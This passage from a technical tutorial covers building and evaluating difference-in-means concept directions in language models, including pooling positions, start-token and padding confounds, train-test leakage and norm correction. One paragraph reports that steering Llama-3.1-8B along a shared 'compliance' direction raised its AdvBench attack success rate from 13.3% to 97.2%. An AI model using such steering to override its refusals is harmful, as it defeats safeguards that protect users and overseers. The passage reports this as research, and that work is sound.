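An average over all prompt tokens suits concepts that run through the whole prompt, such as its language or formality. It is riskier when the classes have different instructions, because the average also reflects how those instructions are worded. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) built directions for character traits from responses written under opposite instructions, such as an instruction to always be humorous and its opposite. They computed the prompt average, the response average and the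 activation at the last prompt token, and used the response average in their experiments.

The response average suits concepts that show in how a model writes. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used it for ten human values, such as benevolence and power. For each value, the two classes were responses that expressed it and responses that did not. They built "intrinsic" vectors from responses written without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and "prompted" vectors from responses written under a system prompt that asked the model to prioritise the value.

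To check the choice of position, Han and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from only the first, middle or final five tokens of each response. They added each vector with a weight of 5 and gave the model a questionnaire about its values, scored from 1 to 6. The average changes in score were:

| Model and vector | All tokens | First 5 | Middle 5 | Final 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, intrinsic | +2.43 | +2.10 | +0.13 | +0.96 |
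| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | +2.84 | +2.29 | +0.81 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, intrinsic | +1.42 | −0.12 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | +1.88 | +0.62 | −1.76 | −1.20 |

Han and colleagues conclude that information about values is spread across the whole response. The full average did best in every row, but noise and vector length changed along with token position. An average of five tokens is noisier than an average of a whole response, and the extra noise makes the raw vector longer. At a fixed weight, the short spans may therefore have steered more strongly as well as less accurately. Averaging five tokens drawn at random from the whole response, and rescaling all vectors to the same length, would separate these explanations.

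Averaging over the response doesn't remove the influence of the prompt, because every response token can draw on the text before it. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along their mean raised the attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 13.3% to 97.2%. The researchers think this shared direction represents compliance with system prompts. It could enter the prompted vectors because responses that express the requested value have also followed the instruction.

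A builder can also skip the start of each response, assuming the concept takes time to appear. In the example where the first half of each message gives no sign of formality, skipping that half raises the cosine from 0.60 to 0.83. But skipping the first 50 tokens also removes every text shorter than that, which may affect one class more than the other. The start can also be informative. In all four of Han and colleagues' comparisons, the first five tokens gave better vectors than the middle or final five, possibly because questionnaire answers are short and the model gives them within its first few tokens.

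### Comparing the final token with the mean

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found that averaging over all tokens worked better than using the last token. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples in English followed by a maths question in another language, and steered the model with a vector for the difference between that language and English. They built the vector from parallel texts, each containing six questions with answers. Across 12 languages, average accuracy was 61.0% without steering, 65.9% with vectors from the mean over all tokens, and 59.9% with vectors from the last token. Each language had only 84 test questions, so one answer changes its accuracy by 1.2 points, but the mean did better in 11 languages and tied in Japanese.

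However, the dataset gave the mean an advantage over the last token. Only the questions were in different languages; the reasoning and numerical answers were in English in both versions. The last token therefore followed the same English solution in both classes, some distance after the last word that differed. Kirtane and Huang also point out that the last token may be punctuation, which carries little information about the language.

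Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) mostly found the opposite in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, but they measured reproducibility instead of steering. They used pleased and annoyed messages about the same topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They split the topics into two halves, built a sentiment direction from each half in four models, and took the cosine between the two directions. This cosine is called the split-half agreement, and a later section covers it in detail.

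In English and Hausa, directions from the final token agreed better than directions from the mean in all four models. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in every English comparison but in only two of the four Hausa ones. In Yoruba the results were mixed, and none of the three available intervals excluded zero. In the smallest model, the mean agreed better in Yoruba, at 0.32 compared with 0.10 for the final token.

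These results come from a single split of the topics, with ten used to choose the layer and fifteen to measure agreement. Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with 19 other splits. In the 12-billion-parameter model in English, agreement for the mean was 0.47 on the original split, the lowest of the 20, and the median across splits was 0.72. The original split therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of the final token in that model.

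The two studies are compatible because a sentiment message ends after the text that expresses the sentiment, while Kirtane and Huang's sequences end in a language that both classes share. A reproducible direction can also steer poorly or represent something other than the concept.

### Using a direction at another position

A direction that separates the classes at one position may not do so at another. Suppose a direction built at the last prompt token has a cosine of 0.3 with the formality vector δ at the response tokens. The classes there are 3 standard deviations apart along δ, but only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 apart along this direction, so the AUROC is 0.74 instead of the 0.98 that δ gives. A cut-off transfers even less well than a ranking, because the average activation differs between positions for reasons unrelated to the concept.

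In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) built a direction at one token position in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it at another. The direction came from activations at the final prompt token, on questions with a passage that either agreed or conflicted with the model's own knowledge. For the test, the model split a biography with an altered year into separate claims. Yen measured how well the direction, applied at the end of each claim, separated claims that copied the altered year from claims that restored the true one. The transferred difference-in-means direction had AUROCs from 0.19 to 0.92, while directions built on the claims themselves had AUROCs from 0.86 to 1.00. The task changed as well as the position, so the drop can't be attributed to position alone.

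Steering usually applies a direction at positions other than the one where the builder read it, so where to apply it is a separate choice. Davarmanesh and colleagues, for example, read one template token and added the vector to all tokens. Kirtane and Huang compared four places to add their mean-based vectors. Accuracy was 64.8% when they steered the worked examples, 63.9% for the question, 63.7% for the whole prompt, and 63.2% for the single token after the examples. These differences are small, and the best option varied by language.

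### Weighting texts or weighting tokens

One way to average over several texts is to average the tokens within each text and then average those results, as Han and colleagues did. The other is to pool all the tokens in a class and take a single average, which weights each text by its length. If one text has 10 tokens and another has 190, averaging within texts first gives each a weight of 50%, while pooling gives the longer text 95%.

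Unequal weights reduce the effective number of texts. If text t has Tₜ tokens, pooling n texts gives about as much noise as an equally weighted average of

(Σ Tₜ)² / Σ Tₜ²

texts, provided that the average activation of a text varies equally for all lengths. If half of the messages in each class have 10 tokens and half have 190, this is 55% of n, so 50 messages count as about 28. The noise term rises from 4 to 7.2, and the cosine with δ falls from 0.83 to 0.74.

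Pooling is the better choice only when most of the noise comes from variation between tokens of the same text. If texts differ with variance τ² and the tokens within a text vary independently with variance σ², the average over a text's T tokens has variance τ² + σ²/T. The best weight for each text is proportional to the inverse of that variance. When τ² is zero, this weight is proportional to T, which is equivalent to pooling. When σ² is small compared with τ², equal weights are close to optimal. Texts usually differ in topic, author and format, so equal weights are the safer default.

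Pooling can also unbalance classes that were balanced by message count. Suppose half of the formal messages and half of the casual ones are about work, and the rest are about weekends. Formal messages have 190 tokens if they are about work and 10 if they are about weekends, while all casual messages have 100. Work messages then contribute 95% of the formal tokens but only 50% of the casual ones. With topic means 10 apart, as before, the confound has length 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, while the concept itself has length 3. Averaging within each message first removes the confound.

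### Special tokens, padding and duplicated start tokens

The start token often has a much larger activation than ordinary tokens. In many models it also acts as an attention sink, receiving a lot of attention whatever the text contains. Davarmanesh and colleagues left it out of their statistical test of attention for this reason. Although the start token is the same in every text, its share of a mean over T tokens is 1/T, so its contribution depends on the length of the text.

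Let s be the activation at the start token and u the average activation at the other tokens. The mean over a text of T tokens is u + (s − u)/T. If m₊ and m₋ are the averages of 1/T in the two classes, the start token adds

(s − u)(m₊ − m₋)

to d. Suppose all formal messages have 40 tokens and all casual ones have 20, and s − u has length 400. The start token then contributes a vector of length 400 × (1/20 − 1/40) = 10, compared with 3 for the concept. If the two are at right angles, the cosine between d and δ for 50 messages per class falls from 0.83 to 0.28. Leaving the start token out of the mean removes this confound completely. Other fixed tokens, such as those of a chat template, cause a smaller version of the same problem.

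Padding causes a similar error. To process several texts at once, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. In a batch padded to 100 tokens, a 20-token message is 80% padding and a 40-token message is 60% padding, so if the mean includes padding, the difference in length between the classes again enters d. When the padding is on the right, taking the last position in the array also returns a padding token for every text except the longest. Said and colleagues avoided both errors with the attention mask, which marks the real tokens. They took the final position with a mask value of 1, or averaged over all such positions. Their average still included special tokens.

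A duplicated start token is easy to miss. Some chat templates insert the start token when they format a conversation, and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) then adds another. A builder who skips only the first token leaves the second in the mean. If the second token's activation is equally extreme, the confound in the example stays at 10 when the builder skips one token and doubles to 20 when the builder skips neither. If only one of two data sets has the duplicate, their activations also differ for a reason unrelated to the texts. Yen found duplicated start tokens in the code for the experiment described above and warns that they can change the conclusions of such studies.

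### Checking for text length

Said and colleagues tested how much each sentiment direction overlapped with text length. They averaged the two activations in every contrast pair, so that the sentiment mostly cancelled, and split the pairs at the median word count. They then subtracted the mean of the shorter pairs from the mean of the longer pairs to get a length direction. They accepted only layers where the length overlap, the absolute cosine between the length and sentiment directions, was below 0.15.

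With mean pooling on Yoruba text, the sentiment direction at layer 2 of the AfroLlama model was almost the same as the length direction. Its length overlap was 0.997, even though its split-half agreement was 0.943, which would normally suggest an excellent direction. Said and colleagues don't identify the cause, but a start token with an extreme activation would produce this pattern, because the sentiment direction, the length direction and the directions from each half of the data would all point along s − u.

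The cut-off of 0.15 is somewhat arbitrary. Said and colleagues also tried 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, and the choice changed which layer qualified, or whether any did, in 8 of 24 combinations of model, language and pooling method. Two unrelated directions also overlap by chance. In the 100 dimensions of the running example, their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its absolute value exceeds 0.15 about 13% of the time. A moderate overlap is so common by chance that it is weak evidence of a problem, though an overlap near 1 is decisive.

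Without contrast pairs, a builder can compute a length direction within each class and average the two. This keeps the concept out of the length direction even if formal messages are longer than casual ones. If the concept direction overlaps heavily with the length direction, the builder can remove special tokens from the mean, match the lengths of the classes, or average within length bands as described in the previous section.

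### Choosing and reporting a position

No position is best for every concept, because where the text reveals the concept and which confounds are present at each position depend on the data. The intended use narrows the choice. For example, a detector that runs before the model responds can only use prompt tokens, while one that monitors a response needs a direction that works on response tokens.

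1. Print the tokens of a few texts from each class and mark the ones that enter the mean. Count the start tokens and check which token is last.
2. Process a few texts singly and again in a padded batch. The vectors should match apart from rounding error.
3. List two to four candidate positions before looking at any results. One run of the model can supply the activations for all of them.
4. Build a direction for each candidate, averaging within each text first, and compute its length overlap.
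5. Compare the candidates on data that neither builds the direction nor provides the final test. When comparing them for steering, give the added vectors the same length relative to the activations.

The report should give enough detail for someone else to compute the same vector. "Mean-pooled activations" doesn't specify the text range, the special tokens or the weighting. A full description might read: "We averaged layer 14 activations over all response tokens except the end marker, first within each response and then across responses. Each input had one start token. The classes had 50 responses each, with average lengths of 40 and 20 tokens. We also tried the last prompt token and the first five response tokens."

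## Keeping building data and test data apart

A difference-in-means direction separates the texts used to build it better than it separates new ones. In the running example, with 50 messages per class, a direction for a concept that doesn't exist has an AUROC of about 0.92 on its building set (the texts used to compute the class averages) and about 0.5 on new texts. A researcher therefore needs a test set of separate texts. Separate texts can still cause leakage if they are related to texts in the building set, as paraphrases and contrast pairs are. Leakage is any route by which information about the test examples enters the building of a direction or the choice of its settings.

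### Why building data score too high

Take a formal message x₁ from the building set and write it as x₁ = μ₊ + e₁, where e₁ is its noise, or whatever sets it apart from the average formal message. The formal average contains x₁/n₊, so d contains e₁/n₊. The score x₁·d therefore includes the term

e₁·e₁/n₊ = ‖e₁‖²/n₊

which is never negative. Its average is tr(Σ)/n₊, or 100/50 = 2. Casual messages enter d with a minus sign, so the same term lowers their scores by 2 on average. The noise in a new message is independent of d and adds no such term.

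The average values of x·d for the two classes differ by ‖δ‖² = 9 on new messages and by 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 on the building messages. Dividing by the typical length of d, 3.61, gives a gap of 2.5 standard deviations on new messages and 3.6 on the building messages, compared with a true gap of 3 along δ. The AUROC is 0.96 on new messages and 0.99 on the building messages.

If the concept doesn't exist, δ is zero and d consists only of noise. The gap between the building projections is then the length of d, because (x̄₊ − x̄₋)·d̂ = ‖d‖. Its square has an expected value of tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). The variance of the scores along d is about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), since the noise in d has the same pattern of covariance as the activations. Dividing the first expression by the second and taking the square root gives a gap of about

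√(k(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

standard deviations, where k is the effective dimension, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). With k = 100 and 50 messages per class, the gap is √(100 × 0.04) = 2, and the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

| Messages per class | No concept: building gap | No concept: building AUROC | Real concept: building gap | Real concept: test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
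| 100 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

With five messages per class, the building set separates almost perfectly whether or not the concept exists. As the sample grows, the building gap falls towards 3 and the test gap rises towards it. When the noise has equal variance in all directions, as it does here, the product of the two gaps averages ‖δ‖², so their geometric mean, √(3.61 × 2.50) = 3.0, is a rough estimate of the true gap.

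Contrast pairs reduce the inflation but don't remove it. Suppose the two members of each pair share 80% of their variance. The differences within pairs then have a total variance of 2 × 20 = 40, so with 50 pairs the noise term is 40/50 = 0.8 instead of 4. For a concept that doesn't exist, the building gap is √0.8 = 0.89 and the AUROC is 0.74. But the positive member still scores higher than its partner in 92% of the building pairs.

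With very little data, a researcher can use leave-one-out scoring, which rebuilds the direction without each message before scoring it. Rebuilding takes little computation because only one class average changes, from x̄₊ to (n₊x̄₊ − x₁)/(n₊ − 1). This removes the ‖e₁‖²/n₊ term. The gap between the average leave-one-out values of x·d in the two classes equals the unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the class means that Chen and Qin derived for gene data. However, leave-one-out scoring doesn't help if messages related to the one being scored remain in the building set.

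### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists met the same problem when choosing which measurements to analyse. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn that selecting among noisy measurements can make an otherwise sound analysis circular. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulated brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B, and not to C or D. The analysis locates the region by looking for places that respond more to A than to D, which favours places where noise raised the response to A. In the same data, A then appears to produce a stronger response than B (p < 0.01), although the true difference is zero. Locating the region with independent data removes the distortion.

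Building a concept direction also means selecting, out of all possible directions, the one along which the class averages in this particular sample are furthest apart. Along any unit vector u, the averages of the two building classes differ by u·d, which is largest when u points along d.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that circular analysis "recruits the noise" to inflate a result. In one example, researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons after a manipulation, so they divide the neurons by their initial activity. The quieter neurons then appear to become more active and the more active ones less active, but noise alone can produce this pattern through regression to the mean. Another common form of circular analysis is removing outliers by a criterion related to the result. The equivalent for a concept direction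 would be to drop "ambiguous" texts because they score near the cut-off and then report the AUROC for the remaining texts.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that single neurons in language models respond much less selectively to a concept on held-out data than on the data used to select them. The paper measures selectivity with d′, the gap between two average responses in standard deviations. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the selection data and about 2 on held-out data. Several concepts scored lower on held-out data than the level obtained with pseudo-concepts.

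Selecting one neuron and averaging over all dimensions inflate the result by different amounts. Suppose a model has 10,000 unselective neurons with independent Gaussian responses. With 50 examples per class, each neuron's measured gap has a standard deviation of √(2/50) = 0.2, and the largest gap is about 0.8. With the same number of examples, a difference in means over 100 dimensions reaches 2, because it combines the chance differences from every dimension. A drop in d′ from 6 to 2 would require far fewer than 50 examples, or neurons that respond rarely but strongly.

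### Relatives with the same label

A test text can be new and still have close relatives in the building set. Let a test message have m relatives with the same label among the n building messages of its class, and let s be the noise that they all share. The relatives add ms/n to the class average, which moves the test message's score by

m‖s‖²/n

towards the correct class.

Suppose a researcher generates messages from ten formal templates, such as "I would be grateful for [item] by [day]", and ten casual ones. The building set contains five messages from each template, or 50 per class, and the test set contains other messages from the same templates. If the template accounts for half of the variance, ‖s‖² is about 50, and the five building messages that share a test message's template shift its score by 5 × 50/50 = 5 towards the correct class.

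The templates also make d noisier. The template part of the noise averages over only ten templates and the rest over 50 messages, so each class contributes 50/10 + 50/50 = 6 to the expected squared length of d, or 12 for both. If the model represents no difference between formal and casual text, d has a length of about √12 = 3.46, and the gap on the test set is (5 + 5)/3.46 = 2.9. This gives an AUROC of 0.98, even though no test message appears in the building set and the model doesn't represent the concept. On messages from new templates, the AUROC is 0.5. If the model does represent the concept and δ has length 3, the AUROC is nearly 1.00 with the old templates and 0.92 with new ones.

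The same calculation shows how much data the researcher really has. If ρ is the share of the variance that m relatives have in common, n messages in groups of m are worth only

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the template example this is 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17 messages per class.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes pseudoreplication as the mistake of treating related observations as independent. In his example, ten measurements are taken on each of two rats from a population with a true mean of 50. The 95% confidence interval is 32.9 to 40.2 if the 20 measurements are treated as independent, but −46.3 to 119.4 if the sample is the two rats, which are too few to estimate the population mean precisely. More measurements on the same rats don't narrow the correct interval, just as more messages from the same ten templates add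 little to the direction. Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

### Contrast partners with the opposite label

Splitting contrast pairs between the building and test sets makes the direction look worse than it is. The formal and casual versions of a message share a component s, such as their topic. If the casual version is in the building set, d contains −s/n₋, which lowers the formal version's score in the test set by ‖s‖²/n₋. If the formal version is in the building set, d contains s/n₊, which raises the casual version's score by ‖s‖²/n₊. Either way, the test message's score moves towards the wrong class.

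Suppose there are 100 contrast pairs for a weak concept, with δ of length 1, and pair members again share 80% of their variance, so ‖s‖² is about 80. The researcher ignores the pairs and randomly assigns 80% of the messages to the building set. Each class then has about 80 building messages, and each test message has an 80% chance that its partner is one of them. When it is, the test message's score x·d moves by 80/80 = 1 in the wrong direction. Without this leakage, formal test messages would score higher than casual ones by ‖δ‖² = 1 on average. The leakage reduces this difference by 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so the formal messages score 0.6 lower on average.

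The noise term for this split is 0.9, because many pairs lie entirely in the building set, where the shared parts cancel. The length of d is about √1.9 = 1.38, so the gap on the test set is −0.44 standard deviations and the AUROC is about 0.38. If the researcher instead puts 80 complete pairs in the building set and 20 in the test set, the noise term is 40/80 = 0.5. The gap is then 1/√1.5 = 0.82 standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.72.

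| Length of δ | AUROC, messages split at random | AUROC, whole pairs split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The problem is hard to notice when the concept is strong, because an AUROC of 0.95 looks normal. When there is no concept, the AUROC is far below chance, and a researcher who assumed that the direction had the wrong sign could flip it and report 0.86 for a concept that doesn't exist. An AUROC well below 0.5 on data from the same source as the building set is a reason to check the split first.

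Yen found this kind of leakage in his experiment on conflicts between a passage and the model's own knowledge. His training data, NQ-Swap, contains each question twice, once with the original passage and once with a different name in place of the answer. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. Yen trained logistic regression on 852 activations. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when he split the rows at random and 0.56 when he kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split.

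The true accuracy at layer 8 was close to chance, so even moderate leakage could reverse the result, as in the weak-concept example. At the best layer, accuracy was about 0.88 with the pairs kept together. Logistic regression can also fit individual training examples more closely than a difference in means, which may make the leakage stronger. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy from a split with this leakage is no basis for choosing a layer. The section on layers and strengths covers this use of test data.

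Some data sets contain both paraphrases of a message and partners with the opposite label. If a researcher writes five paraphrases of each formal message and five of its casual partner, a random split raises scores because of the paraphrases and lowers them because of the partners. These errors may roughly cancel, so a plausible AUROC doesn't show that the split was sound.

### How to split the data

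The first step is to list everything that two texts might share apart from the label.

| Shared unit | Example | Labels of relatives | Likely error from a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | Formal and casual versions of one request | Opposite | Score too low |
| Paraphrases | Five rewordings of one casual message | Same | Score too high |
| Template | Messages with the same opening phrase | Usually the same | Score too high |
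| Topic or entity | Messages about one person or event | Either | Depends on the mix |
| Author | Messages by one employee | Often the same | Usually too high |
| Generating prompt | Texts written under one instruction | Usually the same | Score too high |

The next step is to split the data by the largest shared unit. If 100 contrast pairs cover 20 topics, holding out whole topics also keeps the pairs together. Texts can also be linked through different attributes. If message A shares a topic with B, and B shares a template with C, all three belong on the same side of the split. Moving whole groups can unbalance the classes, so both sides should be checked for a similar mix.

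Which units to keep apart depends on how the researcher will use the direction. A company that wants to score messages from the same four employees can test on new messages by those employees. To claim that the direction works for other people, it has to test on employees who are not in the building set. With only four employees in the data, even that test is weak evidence about everyone else.

Near-duplicates are common in scraped and machine-generated text. The researcher can catch the simplest ones by converting everything to lower case, stripping punctuation and removing exact copies. For the rest, the researcher can use shared word sequences or text embeddings to find the most similar building text for each test text, then read the closest matches. In the running example, if 10% of test messages are copies of building messages, the AUROC for an absent concept rises from 0.50 to about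 0.55. This small increase can matter because many of the differences that papers report between methods are also small.

Any processing that learns from the data should use only the building set. Subtracting one common mean from all activations is harmless, because it cancels in d and shifts all scores equally. Scaling each coordinate by its standard deviation on the full data leaks a little information about the test set, and any step that uses the labels can leak a lot. Suppose there are 100 messages per class and no real difference between the classes. A researcher first keeps the 20 coordinates in which the two full classes differ most, then builds a direction from half of the messages and tests it on the other half. The AUROC on the test half is about 0.69, because the researcher also used the test messages to choose the coordinates. Choosing the coordinates from the building half alone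 brings it back to 0.5.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this when they studied whether activations show that an answer is correct. One of their methods, partial least squares, uses the labels to find the directions most closely related to correctness. They fitted both this step and the scaling of the activations only on each classifier's training data.

### Splits crossed on two factors

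Sometimes each example combines two items that both recur throughout the data, so splitting by one leaves the other in both the building and test sets. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, which examines whether models can report changes to their own activations. The trials combined different concepts with different contexts, each a set of ten candidate tokens. In each trial, they added a concept vector at one of the ten tokens and asked the model to name the position or answer "none".

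Zou and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction from trials in which the model named a position and trials in which it answered "none", to see at which layers the activations differed. They rescaled every activation to length one before averaging. Models report some concepts more readily than others, and contexts could have a similar effect, so a direction could separate these trials partly by recognising particular concepts or contexts. Holding out only concepts would leave contexts from the building data in the test set, and vice versa.

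They therefore split both factors in half:

| | First 15 contexts | Other 15 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 concepts | Build | Not used |
| Other 50 concepts | Not used | Test |

If every concept appears in every context, 750 of the 3,000 combinations are used to build the direction and 750 to test it. The other 1,500 share either a concept or a context with the building set, so they can't count toward the final score, but they can help explain it. For instance, if a direction does well on old concepts in new contexts but poorly when both are new, it probably depends on the particular concepts used to build it.

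Rotating the roles of the four cells lets every trial serve as test data once, but requires building four directions. Finer divisions leave out less data for each direction. With five groups of concepts and five of contexts, each direction uses 64% of the combinations for building and 4% for testing, and leaves out 32%. Testing on every combination then requires 25 directions.

Selecting concepts before splitting the data limits what the test results cover. Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary on calibration contexts and kept the 300 concepts whose positions the model named most accurately. They then divided the 300 into training, validation and test sets. Because the calibration contexts were separate, the screening didn't leak into the test contexts. But as they point out, their test results apply only to concepts that pass such a screening.

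### Grouped cross-validation or one fixed split

With few groups, a single test set may be too small to give a useful measurement. Grouped cross-validation instead divides the groups into several parts, called folds. It builds a direction on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. Cho and colleagues used five folds on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They kept all answers to a question in the same fold, which avoids leakage from paraphrased answers and from pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

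Each fold has its own direction, so the scores from different folds aren't directly comparable. Activations usually have a large common mean, and its projection changes whenever the direction changes. The AUROC should therefore be computed within each fold and then averaged.

Cross-validation evaluates the procedure for building a direction, not one particular direction. Researchers usually build the final direction from all the data, so it is typically a little better than the directions from the folds. How much better depends on the sample size. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues' method of comparing an activation's distances to the two class averages reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Leaving out a fifth of the data matters more where AUROC is still rising steeply with sample size.

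One fixed split is better when the exact vector matters, for example when the researcher plans to publish it or use it for steering. It also lets others compare their methods on the same test texts. But the test set must be large enough. With 50 independent messages per class, the AUROC for a direction unrelated to the concept has a standard deviation of about 0.06 and falls between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of test sets.

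Results also vary with the choice of building data. Yen repeated the split of his training data 20 times, and the AUROC of the resulting classifiers on his biography data had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the layer. If there is enough data, repeating the split a few times shows whether the main result is typical.

Confidence intervals should also account for the groups. Yen resampled the people in the biographies instead of the individual claims about them. In one comparison this barely changed the interval (0.866 to 0.939, against 0.863 to 0.940 for resampling claims), because the 67 positive claims were about 63 different people. In the template example, where 50 messages come from ten templates, resampling messages instead of templates would make the interval much too narrow.

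### Leakage in steering evaluations

Steering tests measure the model's output instead of projections, but they can leak in a similar way, because the test prompts may repeat the prompts that produced the building texts. If one building question was about lending money to a friend, the vector contains a trace of the model's generous answer. Adding the vector when the model is asked the same question partly reproduces that answer. With 50 questions the trace is small, since each contributes a fiftieth of the average. Reusing an instruction can matter more, because all the building texts often come from just a few instructions.

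*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) built an altruism vector in Qwen 2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas, each combined with five instructions to be altruistic and five to be selfish. It tested the vector on six economic games outside this set, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give to another. Each altruistic instruction was used for about a fifth of the positive class and each dilemma for about a fiftieth, so wording specific to one instruction has ten times as much weight as wording specific to one dilemma. The steering tests avoid most of this problem because they change the activations instead of the instructions. The paper also tested whether projections onto the vector rise when altruistic instructions precede the games. If these were the same five instructions, only the games were held out in that test.

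A judge model can cause leakage even when all the test prompts are new. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how altruistic each response used to build the direction was. They kept a pair only if the positive response scored at least 50 out of 100 and the negative one scored below 50. The same model then rated the steered responses, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge may be circular.

Suppose a judge's rating depends equally on altruism and on warm phrasing, and the two vary independently within each class. If the filter keeps the higher-rated half of the positive responses and the lower-rated half of the negative ones, the remaining classes differ in warmth by 1.1 standard deviations, even if they didn't differ before. The vector then contains warmth as well as altruism. Steering with it makes the responses warmer, so the judge rates them as more altruistic. A filter that removes fewer responses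 has a smaller effect.

The amount of money the model gives is a better check, because it doesn't depend on what the judge regards as altruistic. In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to as much as $55 with it, so the vector did change the model's choices. But in a game about compensating another player for a loss, the altruism ratings tripled at the strongest setting while the offers grew by only half. In a game about trust after a betrayal, a forgiveness vector raised the ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving, so the ratings alone would have given the wrong answer. Ratings from humans, or from a second judge that played no part in the filtering, would show how much of the effect depends on the first judge.

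The texts used to build a direction can also determine how its success is measured. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) had a language model write texts expressing each of 50 concepts, and neutral texts for comparison, from 304 opening phrases. They used these texts to compute the difference-in-means directions and to list the words that counted as expressing the concept, which were those found only in the positive texts. A word that appeared there by chance therefore influenced the direction and also counted as a success when steering made it more likely. For their comparison of steering methods, they avoided this overlap by having a judge model score the outputs instead. They steered from 16 fixed neutral phrases and used cross-validation to choose the strength on some phrases and measure performance on others.

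Repeated outputs add few independent tests. If a researcher samples 50 responses to each of six games, the 300 responses give a precise average for those six games, but the sample size for a claim about games in general is still six.

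## Recording norms and setting the strength of an intervention

Researchers often rescale a difference-in-means direction to length one before they publish it or steer with it. Rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged but discards the vector's original norm, which is the distance between the two class averages. Without that norm, readers can't tell how far apart the classes were or how strong an intervention with a coefficient of 5 would be.

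### What rescaling discards

In the running example with 50 messages per class, d has a length of about 3.61. Adding d to the activation of a casual message moves it by the full distance between the casual and formal averages. Adding the unit vector d̂ moves it by 28% of that distance. For a second concept whose raw vector has length 0.5, adding the unit vector moves the activation by twice the distance between that concept's class averages. Both unit vectors have length one, so a user who has only those vectors can't tell the two cases apart.

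Rescaling also makes failed directions look like successful ones. Fifty randomly labelled messages per class give a raw vector of length 2, but after rescaling it has length 1, the same as a successful direction.

The gap is easier to interpret if you also know the spread of the scores. Two classes whose mean scores are 3 apart have an AUROC of 0.98 if the standard deviation within each class is 1, but only 0.58 if it is 10. A builder should store the standard deviation along d̂ with the norm.

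### Correcting the norm for noise

Sampling noise makes the raw norm too large on average. In the running example, the average is 3.61 when the true gap is 3. Randomly labelled messages give a norm of about 2, with a standard deviation of only 0.14 between samples, so getting a similar norm in every sample is not evidence that the concept exists.

The excess depends on the number of examples, so ranking concepts by raw norm can put them in the wrong order. For example, a concept with a true gap of 4 and 500 messages per class has a typical norm of 4.05, while one with a true gap of 3 and five messages per class has a typical norm of 7.

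To remove the bias, split the data into two independent halves, A and B, and build a raw direction from each. If d_A = δ + ε_A and d_B = δ + ε_B, their dot product is

d_A·d_B = ‖δ‖² + δ·ε_A + δ·ε_B + ε_A·ε_B

The last three terms average to zero because the errors have mean zero and are independent of each other. The expected value is therefore ‖δ‖², and its square root is the gap. The correction removes noise, but confounds remain part of the estimated gap.

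In the running example, each half has 25 messages per class. The dot product averages 9 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a single split typically gives a gap between 2.7 and 3.2. Without a concept, the dot product averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.8 and is negative about half the time. A builder should report a negative value as no measurable gap. Discarding negative results and splitting again would bring back the upward bias.

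Averaging over many splits reduces the variation slightly. The average over all possible splits has a simple formula:

‖d‖² − s₊²/n₊ − s₋²/n₋

where s₊² and s₋² are the total sample variances of the two classes. Here it gives 13 − 2 − 2 = 9. With contrast pairs, the builder subtracts the total variance of the pair differences divided by the number of pairs. Anyone who has the norm, the variances and the counts can make this correction later without access to the texts.

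The halves must not share templates, topics or other sources of related noise. In the earlier example with ten templates per class and no concept, splitting messages at random puts every template in both halves. The dot product then averages about 10, which suggests a gap of 3.2 when the true gap is zero. Keeping each template within one half makes the average zero.

The corrected gap is for reporting, and a builder shouldn't shorten the steering vector to match it. The raw vector, of length 3.61, moves activations by about 3 along δ, and the rest of it is noise at right angles to δ. Shortening the vector to 3 would reduce the movement along δ to about 2.5 without improving the direction.

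### Measuring the consistency of contrast pairs

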